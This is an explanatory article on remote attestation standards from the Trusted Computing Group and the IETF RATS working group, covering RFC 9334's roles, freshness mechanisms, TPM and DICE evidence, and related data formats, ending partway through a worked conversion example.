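# The Trusted Computing Group and the IETF's remote attestation architecture (RATS)

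## Remote attestation and the two bodies that standardise it

In remote attestation, one machine gives another believable information about its own hardware, software and configuration. A company might require it before a laptop joins the office network, or a hospital before it sends patient records to a rented server. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, specifies both hardware that produces this information and data formats that carry it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet. Its Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) working group wrote an architecture for the exchange, which the IETF published in January 2023 as RFC 9334.

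A machine's report about itself is hard to trust because the machine produces it. If an administrator asks a server which operating system it runs, software on the server answers, and an attacker who controls that software can make it send whatever answer an intact server would have sent. Encrypting the connection does not help, because encryption protects a message in transit but does not show whether the message is true. For the report to count as evidence, a part of the machine that the attacker cannot control has to produce it, and the recipient needs a way to check that this part did so.

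### Measurements, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number that anyone can calculate from a file of any size using a public method. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a machine records a measurement of code or configuration, usually a hash, before using it. Anyone who knows the hash of the genuine software can compare it with the measurement.

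A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular key. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. *TCG Attestation Framework and IETF Remote Attestation Procedures* (Smith, 2024) quotes a definition of attestation from NIST, the US standards agency, in which a device signs measurements that it holds securely in hardware, and the requester validates the signature and the measurements.

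No earlier component can measure the one that takes the first measurement, and having it measure itself would bring back the original problem. This component is called a root of trust. It produces no evidence about itself, so someone else, usually the manufacturer, must vouch for it. The root measures the first piece of start-up software and hands control to it, that software measures the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) calls this sequence a chain of trust. Malicious code that enters partway along the chain can falsify every later measurement, but the previous link has already recorded that code's hash. However, a hash identifies only the code that the machine loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in that code.

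A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component, often a separate chip, that keeps keys and measurements away from the computer's main software. It holds measurements in registers that software cannot set to arbitrary values. To record a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces a register's old value *v* with hash(*v* ‖ *m*), the hash of the two joined end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. On request, the TPM signs the register values with a private key that never leaves the TPM in usable form. A TPM does not inspect the computer by itself. Under the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 1*, it needs the cooperation of a "Trusted Building Block" elsewhere in the machine to attest.

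The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is designed for small devices that have no room for a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group describes it as a way to give them a unique cryptographic identity with minimal hardware. Each device contains its own secret. At power-on, a small hardware mechanism combines that secret with a measurement of the first code to run, blocks further access to the secret until the next restart, and passes the result to that code, which derives keys from it. If the code has been altered, the result and the keys will be different, so the code cannot sign as the original did. Each layer of software can repeat this process for the layer above.

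### How the TCG and the IETF make specifications

The TCG is a not-for-profit body with an address in Beaverton, Oregon. Companies, government agencies, universities and non-profits can become members. Members can join the work groups that write the specifications and read their drafts. Outsiders can read a draft when the TCG opens it for public comment before publication. Work groups cover single technologies, such as the TPM, or markets, such as PCs and vehicles, and several have written about attestation. Smith listed 15 TCG attestation specifications from five groups and marked the list as incomplete. The TCG set up an Attestation work group to keep the specifications consistent. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation* page gives one aim as sparing the other groups "potentially contradictory" terminology.

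The IETF has no membership, and people take part as individuals through open mailing lists and meetings. A charter defines each working group's task, and participants revise public drafts until they reach rough consensus. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the senior engineers who oversee the technical work, reviews the result before it is published permanently as an RFC. Some RFCs are standards, but the IESG approved the RATS architecture as an Informational RFC, a category that sets no standard for products to meet. Birkholz and colleagues (2023) wrote it to provide a common vocabulary that readers could map their own systems onto.

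The IESG created RATS on 7 March 2019. The group's charter, in the IESG's *WG Action* (2019), listed three existing schemes: the TCG's TPM and its supporting software, attestation from the FIDO Alliance (an industry group for login technology), and Android Keystore, which protects keys on phones. Each worked within its own domain, but according to the charter there was "no interoperable way to create and process attestation evidence" across manufacturers. A service checking devices from several manufacturers had to handle each scheme separately.

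The group's remit has since grown. In 2019 the charter covered the format of claims about a device and the means of sending them, but not the procedure for comparing those claims with expected values. The later charter, on the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page, puts a third party, the Verifier, between the two machines. The Verifier appraises the Evidence (the device's claims about itself) and passes its findings to the Relying Party, which decides how to treat the device. The charter therefore also covers formats for the expected values and for manufacturers' statements about their products. It still excludes formats for the policies that Verifiers and Relying Parties apply.

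### Coordination through people

The two bodies had worked on overlapping problems for a decade before RATS. In the 2000s the TCG's Trusted Network Connect group specified how a device should report its security state before joining a network, and the IETF's Network Endpoint Assessment group worked on the same subject. Steve Hanna of Juniper Networks co-chaired both groups, according to the trade publication Network Computing. In December 2009 the IESG approved one of the IETF group's protocols, PB-TNC, as a proposed standard. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2009) described PB-TNC as equivalent to a TCG protocol, and the *Protocol Action* for a companion protocol, PA-TNC, had similar wording. The first RATS charter listed the Network Endpoint Assessment work among the material to evaluate.

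The TCG announced joint work on attestation on 2 December 2019, nine months after RATS began. In the announcement, *TCG and IETF further cement interoperability in attestation with long-term partnership* (2019), TCG president Joerg Borchert said the organisations had developed standards separately for years before noticing the overlap, and that in practice they were already "working together due to cross membership". Kathleen Moriarty, one of the RATS chairs, had given a keynote at the TCG's members' meeting in Toronto that October. The TCG described no signed agreement or joint committee, although the title uses the word "partnership".

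The IETF also has no appointed liaison manager for the TCG. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the IETF's committee for long-range technical direction, names liaison managers to other organisations. In May 2026, the list on the IETF's *Liaison relationships* page included the World Wide Web Consortium, the telecoms body 3GPP and several ISO committees, but not the TCG. This is weaker evidence of distance between the two bodies than it may seem, because the IETF appoints few liaison managers and prefers that outsiders join its working groups. On the TCG's side, McDonald (2024), in *IDS Liaison Status*, recorded that the mobile work group he co-chaired had an "informal" liaison with the IETF and formal ties to the European standards body ETSI.

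Organisations without a liaison manager can still exchange formal statements. In May 2014 another IETF security group, Security Automation and Continuous Monitoring, sent one to several addressees, including the TCG. The statement, the IETF's *Call for Contributions for the SACM Information Model to TCG* (2014), asked for comments by 4 July. Searches found no formal statement between the TCG and RATS, though one may exist. In September 2025 RATS and the IETF's certificate group sent a long public reply to ETSI, which has no liaison manager either. The reply said that ETSI's draft certificate profile could not be implemented as written, and suggested alternatives (IETF, 2025).

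Individuals link the TCG and the IETF's RATS working group. Ned Smith of Intel and Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology co-wrote RFC 9334 with three others. They also chaired the TCG's Attestation work group, with Dennis Mattoon of Microsoft, while it wrote its framework. Smith has co-chaired RATS since its creation, and the TCG credits Birkholz as the lead proponent of chartering it. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists both, with three co-authors, on the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a draft format for expected values and manufacturers' statements.

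The clearest gain is a shared vocabulary. The TCG's framework defines its main roles and messages with references to the RATS architecture, and Smith described the two as "aligned". An engineer who has learned one body's terms can read the other's documents without relearning them. This is useful because "attestation" has more than one meaning. NIST alone has two definitions, and the second covers any statement that something meets specified requirements.

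A gain in speed is harder to see. The TCG published Part 1 of its framework in November 2025, almost three years after RFC 9334, and Part 1 still cites a 2020 draft of the RATS architecture. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) is a public review draft dated March 2026. RATS had planned to submit CoRIM for publication by March 2024, but CoRIM was on draft 10 in early 2026. Separate teams might well have taken longer, since they would have had to reconcile their terms afterwards, but this can't be tested.

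Shared authorship also makes agreement between the two bodies less useful as a check on quality. Their agreement would be some evidence of a good design if they had reached it independently, but people who write for both can carry a mistake from one document into the other. A more distant relationship can produce detailed public criticism from people who did not write the text, as the ETSI exchange shows.

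RFC 9334 has had some outside review beyond the IESG's. *SoK*, a survey of attestation in confidential computing by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, found that the architecture blurred the difference between a role and the entity that performs it, and that it could not express some of Intel's mechanisms, including attestation between programs on the same machine. The three submitted corrections. Even this review has ties to the same small group, since Thomas Fossati co-wrote CoRIM with Birkholz and Smith. On the TCG's side, nine of the framework's ten named contributors worked for technology companies, including Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and the tenth was Birkholz. If Smith and Birkholz both moved on, the remaining chairs would have no standing channel to rely on.

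Despite common terms, attestation services are not yet interchangeable. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, a Google engineer who works on confidential computing, wrote that the verification services of Google, Microsoft and Intel "all do something different" with the measurements they receive. The engineer praised Arm as the only company to have documented a complete system. Arm's design uses the TCG's DICE to measure the start-up sequence and IETF drafts for the formats around it, so a vendor can combine the two bodies' work.

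### The dispute over attestation on the open internet

The operator of a website can use remote attestation to refuse browsers they dislike, just as a hospital can use it to refuse a compromised server. In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let websites request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. The IAB responded on 25 September with a warning about attestation in general.

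The IAB (2023) distinguished authenticating a user from attesting a client, meaning the user's device or software. Authentication works with any program that follows the protocol, whereas client attestation restricts which programs may take part. The IAB called attestation as RFC 9334 describes it "a valuable security measure" for services that deliberately limit access, but considered it inappropriate for email, the web and other services open to all. It feared that attestation there would lock users into a limited set of applications, hold back new protocols, and obstruct audits and security research. Where an open service needs to defend against fraud, the IAB wanted signals that establish only that a user or client is authentic, with a fallback for people whose devices cannot attest. It pointed to Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol that can convey such a signal without exposing details of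 the device.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data in use, asked the Board to amend the statement. In a reply that its technical council approved on 2 November 2023, the group objected that the title condemned "attestation" without qualification and that the advice, read literally, would block beneficial uses such as detecting unpatched software and protecting cloud workloads from malware. It mainly argued that harm comes from particular rules about whom to exclude, not from signed measurements themselves, so the Board should separate mechanism from policy and criticise those rules.

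According to the IAB's minutes for 24 January (2024), three Board members were to prepare an answer with Hannes Tschofenig, who has also written drafts for RATS. The Board replied on 9 February 2024 (IAB, *Reply to the Confidential Computing Consortium's Liaison Statement*, 2024). The IETF's record lists the September statement as active in its original version.

The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Most of the consortium's examples come from company networks and rented servers, where access is restricted and the Board had already endorsed attestation. The consortium was right that the title claims more than the text supports. The Board's objections concern clients, and a public server can prove to its users what code handles their data without excluding anyone. The consortium's appeal to policy is less convincing, because the operator of an open service writes the policy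 without the visitor's input and, once most devices can attest, loses very little by shutting out the rest. RATS cannot settle the matter through its formats because its charter leaves policy to whoever runs the Verifier and the Relying Party.

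## Roles, messages and freshness in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), defines terms and data flows for remote attestation. It is neutral between processor designs and leaves the wire protocol, the exact format of the messages that machines exchange, to other specifications. Two products can both fit the architecture and still be unable to communicate. Fitting the architecture also does not make a product secure. The RFC lists threats, but the list is meant as requirements for whoever builds a real system.

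In one of the RFC's use cases, a manufacturer sells a device containing a machine-learning model and wants to stop attackers, possibly including the customer, from reading the model. The device stores the model encrypted, and the manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only after a protected environment inside the device passes remote attestation.

### Seven roles and two appraisals

The RFC defines each role by the messages it consumes and produces. It names only the Attester and the Relying Party for the model-key case, so the other role holders in this table are illustrative.

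| Role | Holder in the model-key case | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Protected environment in the device | None | Evidence |
| Verifier | Online attestation service | Evidence, Endorsements, Reference Values, appraisal policy for Evidence | Attestation Results |
| Relying Party | Manufacturer's key server | Attestation Results, appraisal policy for Attestation Results | None (it acts on the result) |
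| Endorser | Maker of the security chip | None | Endorsements |
| Reference Value Provider | Firmware supplier | None | Reference Values |
| Verifier Owner | Administrator of the attestation service | None | Appraisal policy for Evidence |
| Relying Party Owner | Administrator of the key server | None | Appraisal policy for Attestation Results |

Evidence can include configuration data and telemetry as well as measurements. In an Endorsement, an Endorser vouches for a device's capabilities, such as how well it protects its signing key. The Verifier compares Evidence with Reference Values, which engineers often call "known-good values". A policy can require an exact match, accept any value within a range or on a list, or check one claim against another. One organisation can hold several roles, and several machines can share a single role.

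The RFC uses the term "appraisal of Evidence" for the Verifier's judgement of the device's state, and "appraisal of Attestation Results" for the Relying Party's decision about what to do.

The Verifier and Relying Party are separated partly because judging Evidence takes expertise. Evidence varies between vendors, and judging it requires up-to-date Reference Values. Academic protocols have commonly combined the two roles, but *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) attributes industry's move towards separate online Verifiers to this complexity. A Verifier can translate vendor-specific Evidence into a common form, and the key server then needs to recognise only the Verifier's signature, not those of many device makers.

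The split also separates a device's condition from its right to access something. A company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Likewise, the key server could refuse an intact device whose customer has no licence for the model. But a compromised Verifier can approve any device. RFC 9334 suggests that a Relying Party wanting more assurance could first require the Verifier to attest to its own state.

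### Inside the Attester

An Attester contains at least one Attesting Environment, which collects claims and usually signs them, and at least one Target Environment, which the claims describe. Isolating the two should stop the target from forging claims about itself. In a computer with a TPM, the Attesting Environment is the TPM and whatever component sends it measurements.

Environments can change function along the chain of trust. The RFC's example has start-up code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel:

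1. The ROM code measures the bootloader and starts it.
2. The bootloader, until now a Target Environment, becomes an Attesting Environment and measures the kernel.
3. The Evidence carries both sets of claims to the Verifier.

The bootloader must not be able to rewrite the claims about itself, so the ROM code either signs them or stores them where the bootloader cannot write. The Verifier has to accept the bootloader before it can rely on the kernel's measurement. In the model-key case, the kernel would also need to measure the program that runs the model.

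Some machines contain several Attesters. In a large router, each slot may produce its own Evidence while only the main slot can reach the Verifier. The main slot then acts as lead Attester. It collects the other slots' Evidence, adds Evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the Verifier. Part 2 of the Trusted Computing Group's framework warns that when components are discovered over a shared connection, one that does not respond stays hidden. Valid signatures from every reported component therefore do not prove that the report is complete. To check this, the Verifier also needs a description of the intended layout.

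### Trust anchors and the Endorser's word

A trust anchor is a public key that a machine's operator has chosen to accept, together with limits on what the key's holder may vouch for. The key server stores one for the Verifier and uses it to check Attestation Results, and the Verifier stores one for the chip maker. When Evidence arrives, the Verifier checks the device's signature, then checks a certificate in which the chip maker states that only this device's hardware holds the signing key. The cryptographic checks end at the chip maker's key, which the Verifier's administrator installed.

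A root of trust produces no evidence about itself, so no further check is possible. Part 1 of the Trusted Computing Group's framework therefore requires an Endorsement for every root of trust. Part 2 adds that some of the trust has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security. An attacker who steals signing keys at the factory can forge Evidence that passes every later check.

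An operator can narrow this trust by listing individual device keys instead of accepting everything the chip maker endorses. This is useful when only some devices are on the operator's premises, since someone with physical possession of a device can attempt attacks that a remote attacker cannot. Physical possession also makes the model-key case difficult, because the customer holds the device and may be the attacker.

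The RFC also permits unsigned Evidence if a secure channel carries it. The Verifier must trust that the channel's key represents the Attesting Environment, only that environment may supply the Evidence, and a trusted environment must protect the key. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an individual proposal to update the RFC, objects that this breaks the chain back to the manufacturer and leaves only the channel's security. The objection is sound for an ordinary encrypted connection, whose key may be available to any software on the device. If the RFC's conditions hold, the channel key has backing comparable to a signing key's, so the loss of assurance is smaller. But the receiver still cannot prove to anyone else where the Evidence came from, and the RFC warns of "significant risk".

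### Releasing the model key

If the Evidence includes a public key whose matching private key stays inside the protected environment, the server can encrypt the model key so that only this environment can decrypt it. The RFC describes two main routes for the messages.

In the background-check model, named after an employer's checks on an applicant, the Relying Party contacts the Verifier:

1. The device sends its Evidence to the key server.
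2. The server forwards the Evidence to the Verifier without interpreting it.
3. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and returns a signed Attestation Result to the server.
4. The server applies its own policy and, if satisfied, sends the encrypted model key.

Both the key server and the Verifier receive the Evidence. The server does not need to read it, but its operator could unless the device encrypts it for the Verifier.

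In the passport model, the device obtains a result first and carries it to the Relying Party:

1. The device sends its Evidence to the Verifier.
2. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and returns a signed Attestation Result, which the device stores.
3. The device presents the result to the key server.
4. The server checks the Verifier's signature, applies its own policy and, if satisfied, sends the encrypted model key.

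Here only the Verifier receives the Evidence. The server receives the result, which must include the device's public key. This matters for privacy and security because Evidence can identify users or reveal that a device runs firmware with a known weakness. But a very detailed result can reveal the same facts.

A device can use both the passport model and the background-check model. The passport model suits a device that visits several servers within a short time, because the device can show them all the same result. According to Part 1 of the TCG's framework, the background-check model might scale well when a device has a long session with one server.

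A third arrangement keeps the raw Evidence inside the device. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the Verifier inside or next to the protected environment, so that only a signed verdict leaves. This protects private details and avoids exporting what may be gigabytes of memory structures at every check. The RFC already allows a Verifier inside a device, but the manufacturer would still need a reason to trust it, since a compromised Verifier could approve anything.

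### Clocks, nonces and epoch IDs

A signature shows who produced a message but not when. An attacker could record Evidence from an intact device, compromise the device, and send the old Evidence again. The RFC describes three defences against such replays.

With synchronised clocks, the Attester signs a timestamp along with its claims. The Verifier accepts the Evidence if

appraisal time − signing time < threshold,

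where the threshold allows for differences between the clocks. Evidence from 12:00 passes at 12:02 under a five-minute threshold and fails at 12:06. Many protected environments have no clock of their own, however, and cannot trust the one outside.

A nonce is an unpredictable number that the Verifier or Relying Party sends to the Attester, which signs it together with the claims. The Attester can sign only after it receives the nonce, so the Verifier can measure the delay on its own clock. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the Verifier has to remember each nonce it sends. The Attester must not choose the nonce because, as Sardar points out, it could then prepare Evidence in advance and present it after its state had changed.

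Epoch IDs replace individual nonces with an identifier that a distributor periodically sends to all participants. The Attester includes the latest ID in its Evidence, and the Verifier checks it against the few most recent ones. Neither needs a clock, and the Verifier does not have to store a value for each device. But an attacker who delays the IDs on their way to a Verifier can make it accept old Evidence as fresh. Authenticating the IDs and detecting changes in their order do not prevent this. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in July 2026, defines a format for the IDs.

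None of these methods guarantees that a result stays accurate until it expires. Suppose the Verifier issues the device a passport at minute 0, valid for 60 minutes, and the firmware changes at minute 10. The key server can still accept the passport until minute 60, so it could rely on an outdated result for 50 minutes. A five-minute lifetime would reduce that period to at most five minutes, but the Verifier would have to perform 12 appraisals an hour instead of one.

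Suppose the key server sends a nonce at minute 30. If the device signs the nonce and attaches its stored passport, the signature shows that the device is responding now, but the passport still describes minute 0. A DICE device that had restarted into altered firmware would fail this test if its signing key depended on that firmware. If the server instead requires new Evidence containing the nonce, the device cannot reuse old Evidence, and a new measurement will reveal the change. Moustafa and colleagues built a passport protocol on this principle for small sensors. The sensor sends a nonce through the Attester to the Verifier, which includes it in the result, so the Attester cannot reuse an earlier result. The sensor's part of the protocol needs only 6 KB of code.

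A nonce dates the signature, not the measurement. If the device measured its firmware at minute 0 and does not measure again, it can sign that old value at minute 30 with a fresh nonce. The RFC's appendix offers a stricter test:

(appraisal time − nonce time) + (signing time − measurement time) < threshold.

If appraisal comes one minute after the nonce and the measurement is 30 minutes old, the total is 31 minutes, and a Verifier with a five-minute threshold rejects the Evidence. This works only if the Attester reports the measurement's age honestly.

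The device can also change immediately after a successful check. This is especially a problem for key release, because a device that receives the model key at minute 5 can keep it after the passport expires. The server can refuse later requests, but protecting the released key depends on the device.

A nonce also does not show which machine is answering. In a relay attack, a compromised machine forwards the server's nonce to an intact device and presents the reply as its own. Sardar reports that formal analysis of attestation products in use uncovered a flaw of this kind, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In the model-key case, the relaying machine could not decrypt the model key it received, because the server encrypts the key for the intact device. Other uses need a link between the Evidence and the connection that carries it. Mihalcea (2026) is setting out goals for such links for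 an IETF working group in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*.

### What the TCG framework changes

Part 1 of the TCG Attestation Framework adopts the names of the five main roles and both message routes. It relies on the 2020 draft, but those names match the ones in the published RFC, which the public review draft of Part 2 cites. Part 1 assumes that every role has an owner, while the RFC names owners only for the Verifier and the Relying Party.

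Part 1 adds a periodic-recheck model, in which a timer or event starts another round of attestation. The recheck may collect new claims or reassert old ones. In the passport example, rechecking shortens the 50 minutes only if the device measures again. A recheck at minute 30 that repeated the measurement from minute 0 would miss the firmware change.

In the subscription model, also new in Part 1, roles publish messages to subscribers when something changes. A device that reported its new firmware at minute 10 could shorten the misleading period to the time needed to deliver and process the report. But silence might mean that nothing has changed or that an attacker has blocked the message. In one of the RFC's use cases, silence counts as a failure, and a protected timer restarts the device unless fresh Attestation Results keep arriving.

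The IETF's draft counterpart, *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), describes a streaming model and requires updates to include detected changes that have since been reversed. If an attacker briefly swaps the firmware and then restores it, the updates should therefore still include the swap, provided the device detects it. Practice is well behind these designs. According to Spina and colleagues, most current systems check a workload once, usually at start-up.

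Implicit attestation, which Part 1 defines and RFC 9334 does not, needs no outside Verifier. The device can use a secret only while it is in an acceptable state, so using the secret proves that it is in that state. For example, the manufacturer could store the model key in a TPM that releases it only when the measurements match. Part 1 requires an Endorsement here too, because an outsider cannot tell from a signature alone that the key depends on the firmware. Part 2 describes the arrangement as a Verifier and a Relying Party inside the device. The RFC's roles can already express this, so the TCG has added a useful name but not a different basis for trust.

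The documents differ on self-measurement. Part 1 prohibits an Attesting Environment from collecting claims about itself. The RFC allows an implementation to combine the Attesting and Target Environments, although it notes that claims are not normally self-asserted. The TCG's rule is safer, since compromised code can report false claims about itself.

Part 1 is also more precise about time. It defines Evidence as fresh if it matches the device's actual state, and uses recentness as an approximation when the Verifier cannot know that state. At minute 11 of the example, the Evidence is recent but no longer fresh. The RFC defines freshness similarly but tests it by age, so the practical check is much the same.

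A more important difference concerns claims that fail comparison. Under the RFC, the Verifier vouches for its results, and claims become acceptable by matching Reference Values or satisfying policy. In Part 2, the Verifier may retain any authentic claim, even one that contradicts a Reference Value, and the Relying Party's policy determines whether to believe it. The RFC's detailed results also allow this, but if a key server's programmer assumed that the Verifier had removed every failed claim, the server might release the model key to a device with unrecognised firmware. The server's policy should therefore require a positive verdict on the firmware, not just a signed result that mentions it.

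## How evidence in TCG formats is encoded and checked

RFC 9334 explains what Evidence is for but doesn't define its format, so a Verifier needs other specifications to read it. The TCG wrote several. A TPM signs a report of its registers, a DICE device puts its measurements into certificates, and a component such as a network card can describe itself in the TCG's concise evidence format.

### From start-up to verdict with a TPM

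The TCG calls a TPM's measurement registers Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A restart sets them to a known value, usually all zeros. After that, software can change a register only by extending it:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A simpler rule in place of H can show why the order of the measurements matters. It multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the bootloader's measurement is 5 and the kernel's is 7.

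- Bootloader first: 3 × 0 + 5 = 5, then 3 × 5 + 7 = 22.
- Kernel first: 3 × 0 + 7 = 7, then 3 × 7 + 5 = 26.

An attacker can easily cheat the toy rule. If the register holds 26, adding a measurement of 44 returns it to 22, because 3 × 26 + 44 = 122. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a measurement, so malicious code cannot undo its own entry before the next restart.

A register holds one number, which does not reveal what went into it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) therefore has the machine also keep an event log that lists each piece of software with its hash and version. The log can be kept in ordinary storage because checking it against the registers reveals any change to its hashes.

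Once the machine is running, the Verifier sends it a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM combines the values of those registers into a single digest. It then signs a structure called a quote, which contains the digest, the nonce and readings from the TPM's clock. The Verifier receives the quote, the log and a certificate for the TPM's signing key, and makes four checks:

1. **Signature.** The Verifier traces the certificate to a manufacturer it trusts, then checks the signature on the quote. The certificate also identifies the device.
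2. **Nonce.** The nonce in the quote must equal the one the Verifier sent.
3. **Log replay.** The Verifier starts from the reset value and extends it with each hash in the log, as the TPM did. The digest of the resulting values must equal the digest in the quote.
4. **Reference Values.** The Verifier compares each hash in the log with the known-good values.

In the toy example, replaying a log of 5 and 7 gives 22, which matches the quote. If an attacker changes the 7 to an 8, the replay gives 23 and the check fails. The Verifier compares the hashes in the log with Reference Values last, because it can't rely on those hashes until the replay ties them to the quote. Replay authenticates the hashes but not necessarily the labels beside them, so a Verifier should identify software by its hash and not by the file name in the log.

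### RFC 9683 and RFC 9684

The IETF published the procedure by Fedorkow and colleagues as RFC 9683. It applies to routers, switches and firewalls. Every implementation needs a certificate from the manufacturer that identifies the device, TPM quotes with logs, and signed Reference Values. The manufacturer would typically act as both Endorser and Reference Value Provider, but the Verifier Owner decides whom to accept.

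RFC 9683 describes how an administrator can verify that a device's software was authentic when the device started. It does not cover continuous checks of running programs. It also excludes virtual machines and containers, which Fedorkow and colleagues note are increasingly used in network equipment. Such equipment could therefore pass every check in the RFC while running a virtual machine that nobody has measured.

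*A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (RFC 9684; Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) defines the commands in YANG, a language that network engineers use to describe a device's settings and operations. One command requests a quote from a TPM 1.2, another requests one from a TPM 2.0, and a third retrieves the log. The caller must supply a fresh, unpredictable nonce with each quote request. It can also request the log from a chosen entry or time onwards, so that a regular checker doesn't have to download the whole log each time.

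A large router may contain several TPMs, and all of them respond if the caller does not name one. The data model can record which circuit board holds each TPM. But Birkholz and colleagues do not specify how a Verifier determines which measured component each TPM covers, so an operator must get that information from another source.

### DICE certificates

A DICE device can report its software through a chain of certificates, without keeping registers or a log. Each layer of software measures the next, derives a key pair for it, and signs a certificate for the new public key. The certificate also contains the measurement and uses X.509, the format that secure websites use. The manufacturer certifies the device's first key. The Verifier starts from the manufacturer's key, checks each signature in turn, and collects the measurements. Since the certificates contain no nonce, the last layer also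 has to sign a fresh value with its own key.

The main container for the measurements is an extension called DiceTcbInfo. "TCB" stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. D'Amato, Draper and Smith (2025), in *Evidence Transformations*, work through its fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type, vendor, model, layer, index | Which component the entry describes |
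| Version and security version number (SVN) | The release, and a counter that vendors raise after security fixes |
| Firmware identifiers (FWIDs) | Firmware digests, each with the name of its hash algorithm |
| Integrity registers | Numbered registers with their digests |
| Vendor information | Data in the vendor's own format |
| Flags and mask | Nine conditions, such as whether debugging is on |

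The mask shows which flags the device reports. Without it, a Verifier could not tell "debugging is off" from "this device does not report debugging". The TCG is still revising the format, and version 1.3 of its DICE Attestation Architecture was in public review in July 2026.

### Concise evidence over SPDM

A server's processor often cannot read the firmware inside a network card, so it has to request measurements from the card. It can do this using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, maintains the protocol. The card authenticates itself and returns measurements in numbered blocks, each labeled with what it measures, such as permanent code, updatable firmware or hardware settings.

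The TCG's concise evidence format pairs each measurement with a description of the component it came from, including the vendor and model, which a block labelled "updatable firmware" does not identify. The format uses CBOR, a compact binary encoding, and shares many of its structures with CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for Reference Values.

In the procedure by D'Amato and colleagues, the server fetches block 0xFD and forwards its contents to the Verifier. The block contains a table of contents, which holds the concise evidence. If an entry only points to another block, the Verifier has the server fetch that block too. The card signs its measurement response, so the server cannot alter the values without invalidating the signature.

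### The IETF's formats

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed set of claims in CBOR or JSON, a common text format. It can hold a nonce, a device identifier, measurements, and other tokens for separate parts of the device. It can also carry concise evidence as a measurement claim. Most claims are optional, so two products also need a shared profile, a document that specifies which claims to use.

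CoRIM carries information from manufacturers to Verifiers. A CoRIM file might give the expected digest of the firmware for a particular vendor, model and layer. It can also carry Endorsements, such as an individual device's public key.

The Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) can enclose any of these. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that a program can pass a message on without understanding the contents. In its basic form, the wrapper has a type, a value and an optional number that identifies the kind of message. The number is 1 for Reference Values, 2 for Endorsements, 4 for Evidence, 8 for Attestation Results and 16 for appraisal policies. These numbers are added when a wrapper contains more than one kind of message, so a wrapper with both Reference Values and Endorsements has the number 3.

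A wrapper can also hold a collection, such as Evidence from a server's processor, network card and graphics chip. The wrapper has no security of its own, so if nothing ties the items together, an attacker could replace a compromised card's Evidence with a healthy card's. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the Attester to link the items cryptographically, by signing the whole collection or by other means. The TCG's own wrapper supports only part of the IETF's format and cannot encode collections.

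EAT Attestation Results (EAR) is a format for the Verifier's output. It reports findings on a common scale with four tiers: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. The scale comes from a companion draft, Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI). A result can include separate ratings for aspects of a device, such as its software and configuration, and for parts of a composite machine.

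These documents differ a good deal in maturity. The IETF's list for the RATS group gave the following statuses in late November 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| TPM procedure for network devices (RFC 9683) | Informational RFC, December 2024 |
| YANG commands for TPMs (RFC 9684) | Proposed Standard, December 2024 |
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
| CMW (RFC 9999) | Proposed Standard, July 2026 |
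| CoRIM | Draft 12, in working group last call |
| AR4SI | Draft 11 |
| EAR | Draft 06 |
| Evidence Transformations | Draft 03 |

The official announcement, IETF's *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026), confirms the wrapper's number. A working group last call is the group's final round of comments before a draft goes to the IESG. The formats for Evidence and for wrapping messages are therefore stable, but those for Reference Values (CoRIM) and results (EAR) can still change, so a company that builds on either now may have to revise its product.

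### One firmware digest, from certificate to comparison

The Verifier compares Evidence in TCG formats with Reference Values in CoRIM. D'Amato and colleagues convert DiceTcbInfo, concise evidence and SPDM measurements into the internal form that CoRIM defines, so that one comparison procedure works for all three.

Suppose a network card has firmware whose SHA-256 digest begins 9f2c. The card's DICE certificate names the vendor, the model and layer 1, and lists the digest as a firmware identifier. The conversion proceeds as follows:

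1. The Verifier creates an empty record and marks it as Evidence.
2. It copies the vendor, model and layer into the part of the record that describes the component. If the certificate also has a unique device identifier, the Verifier adds it there.
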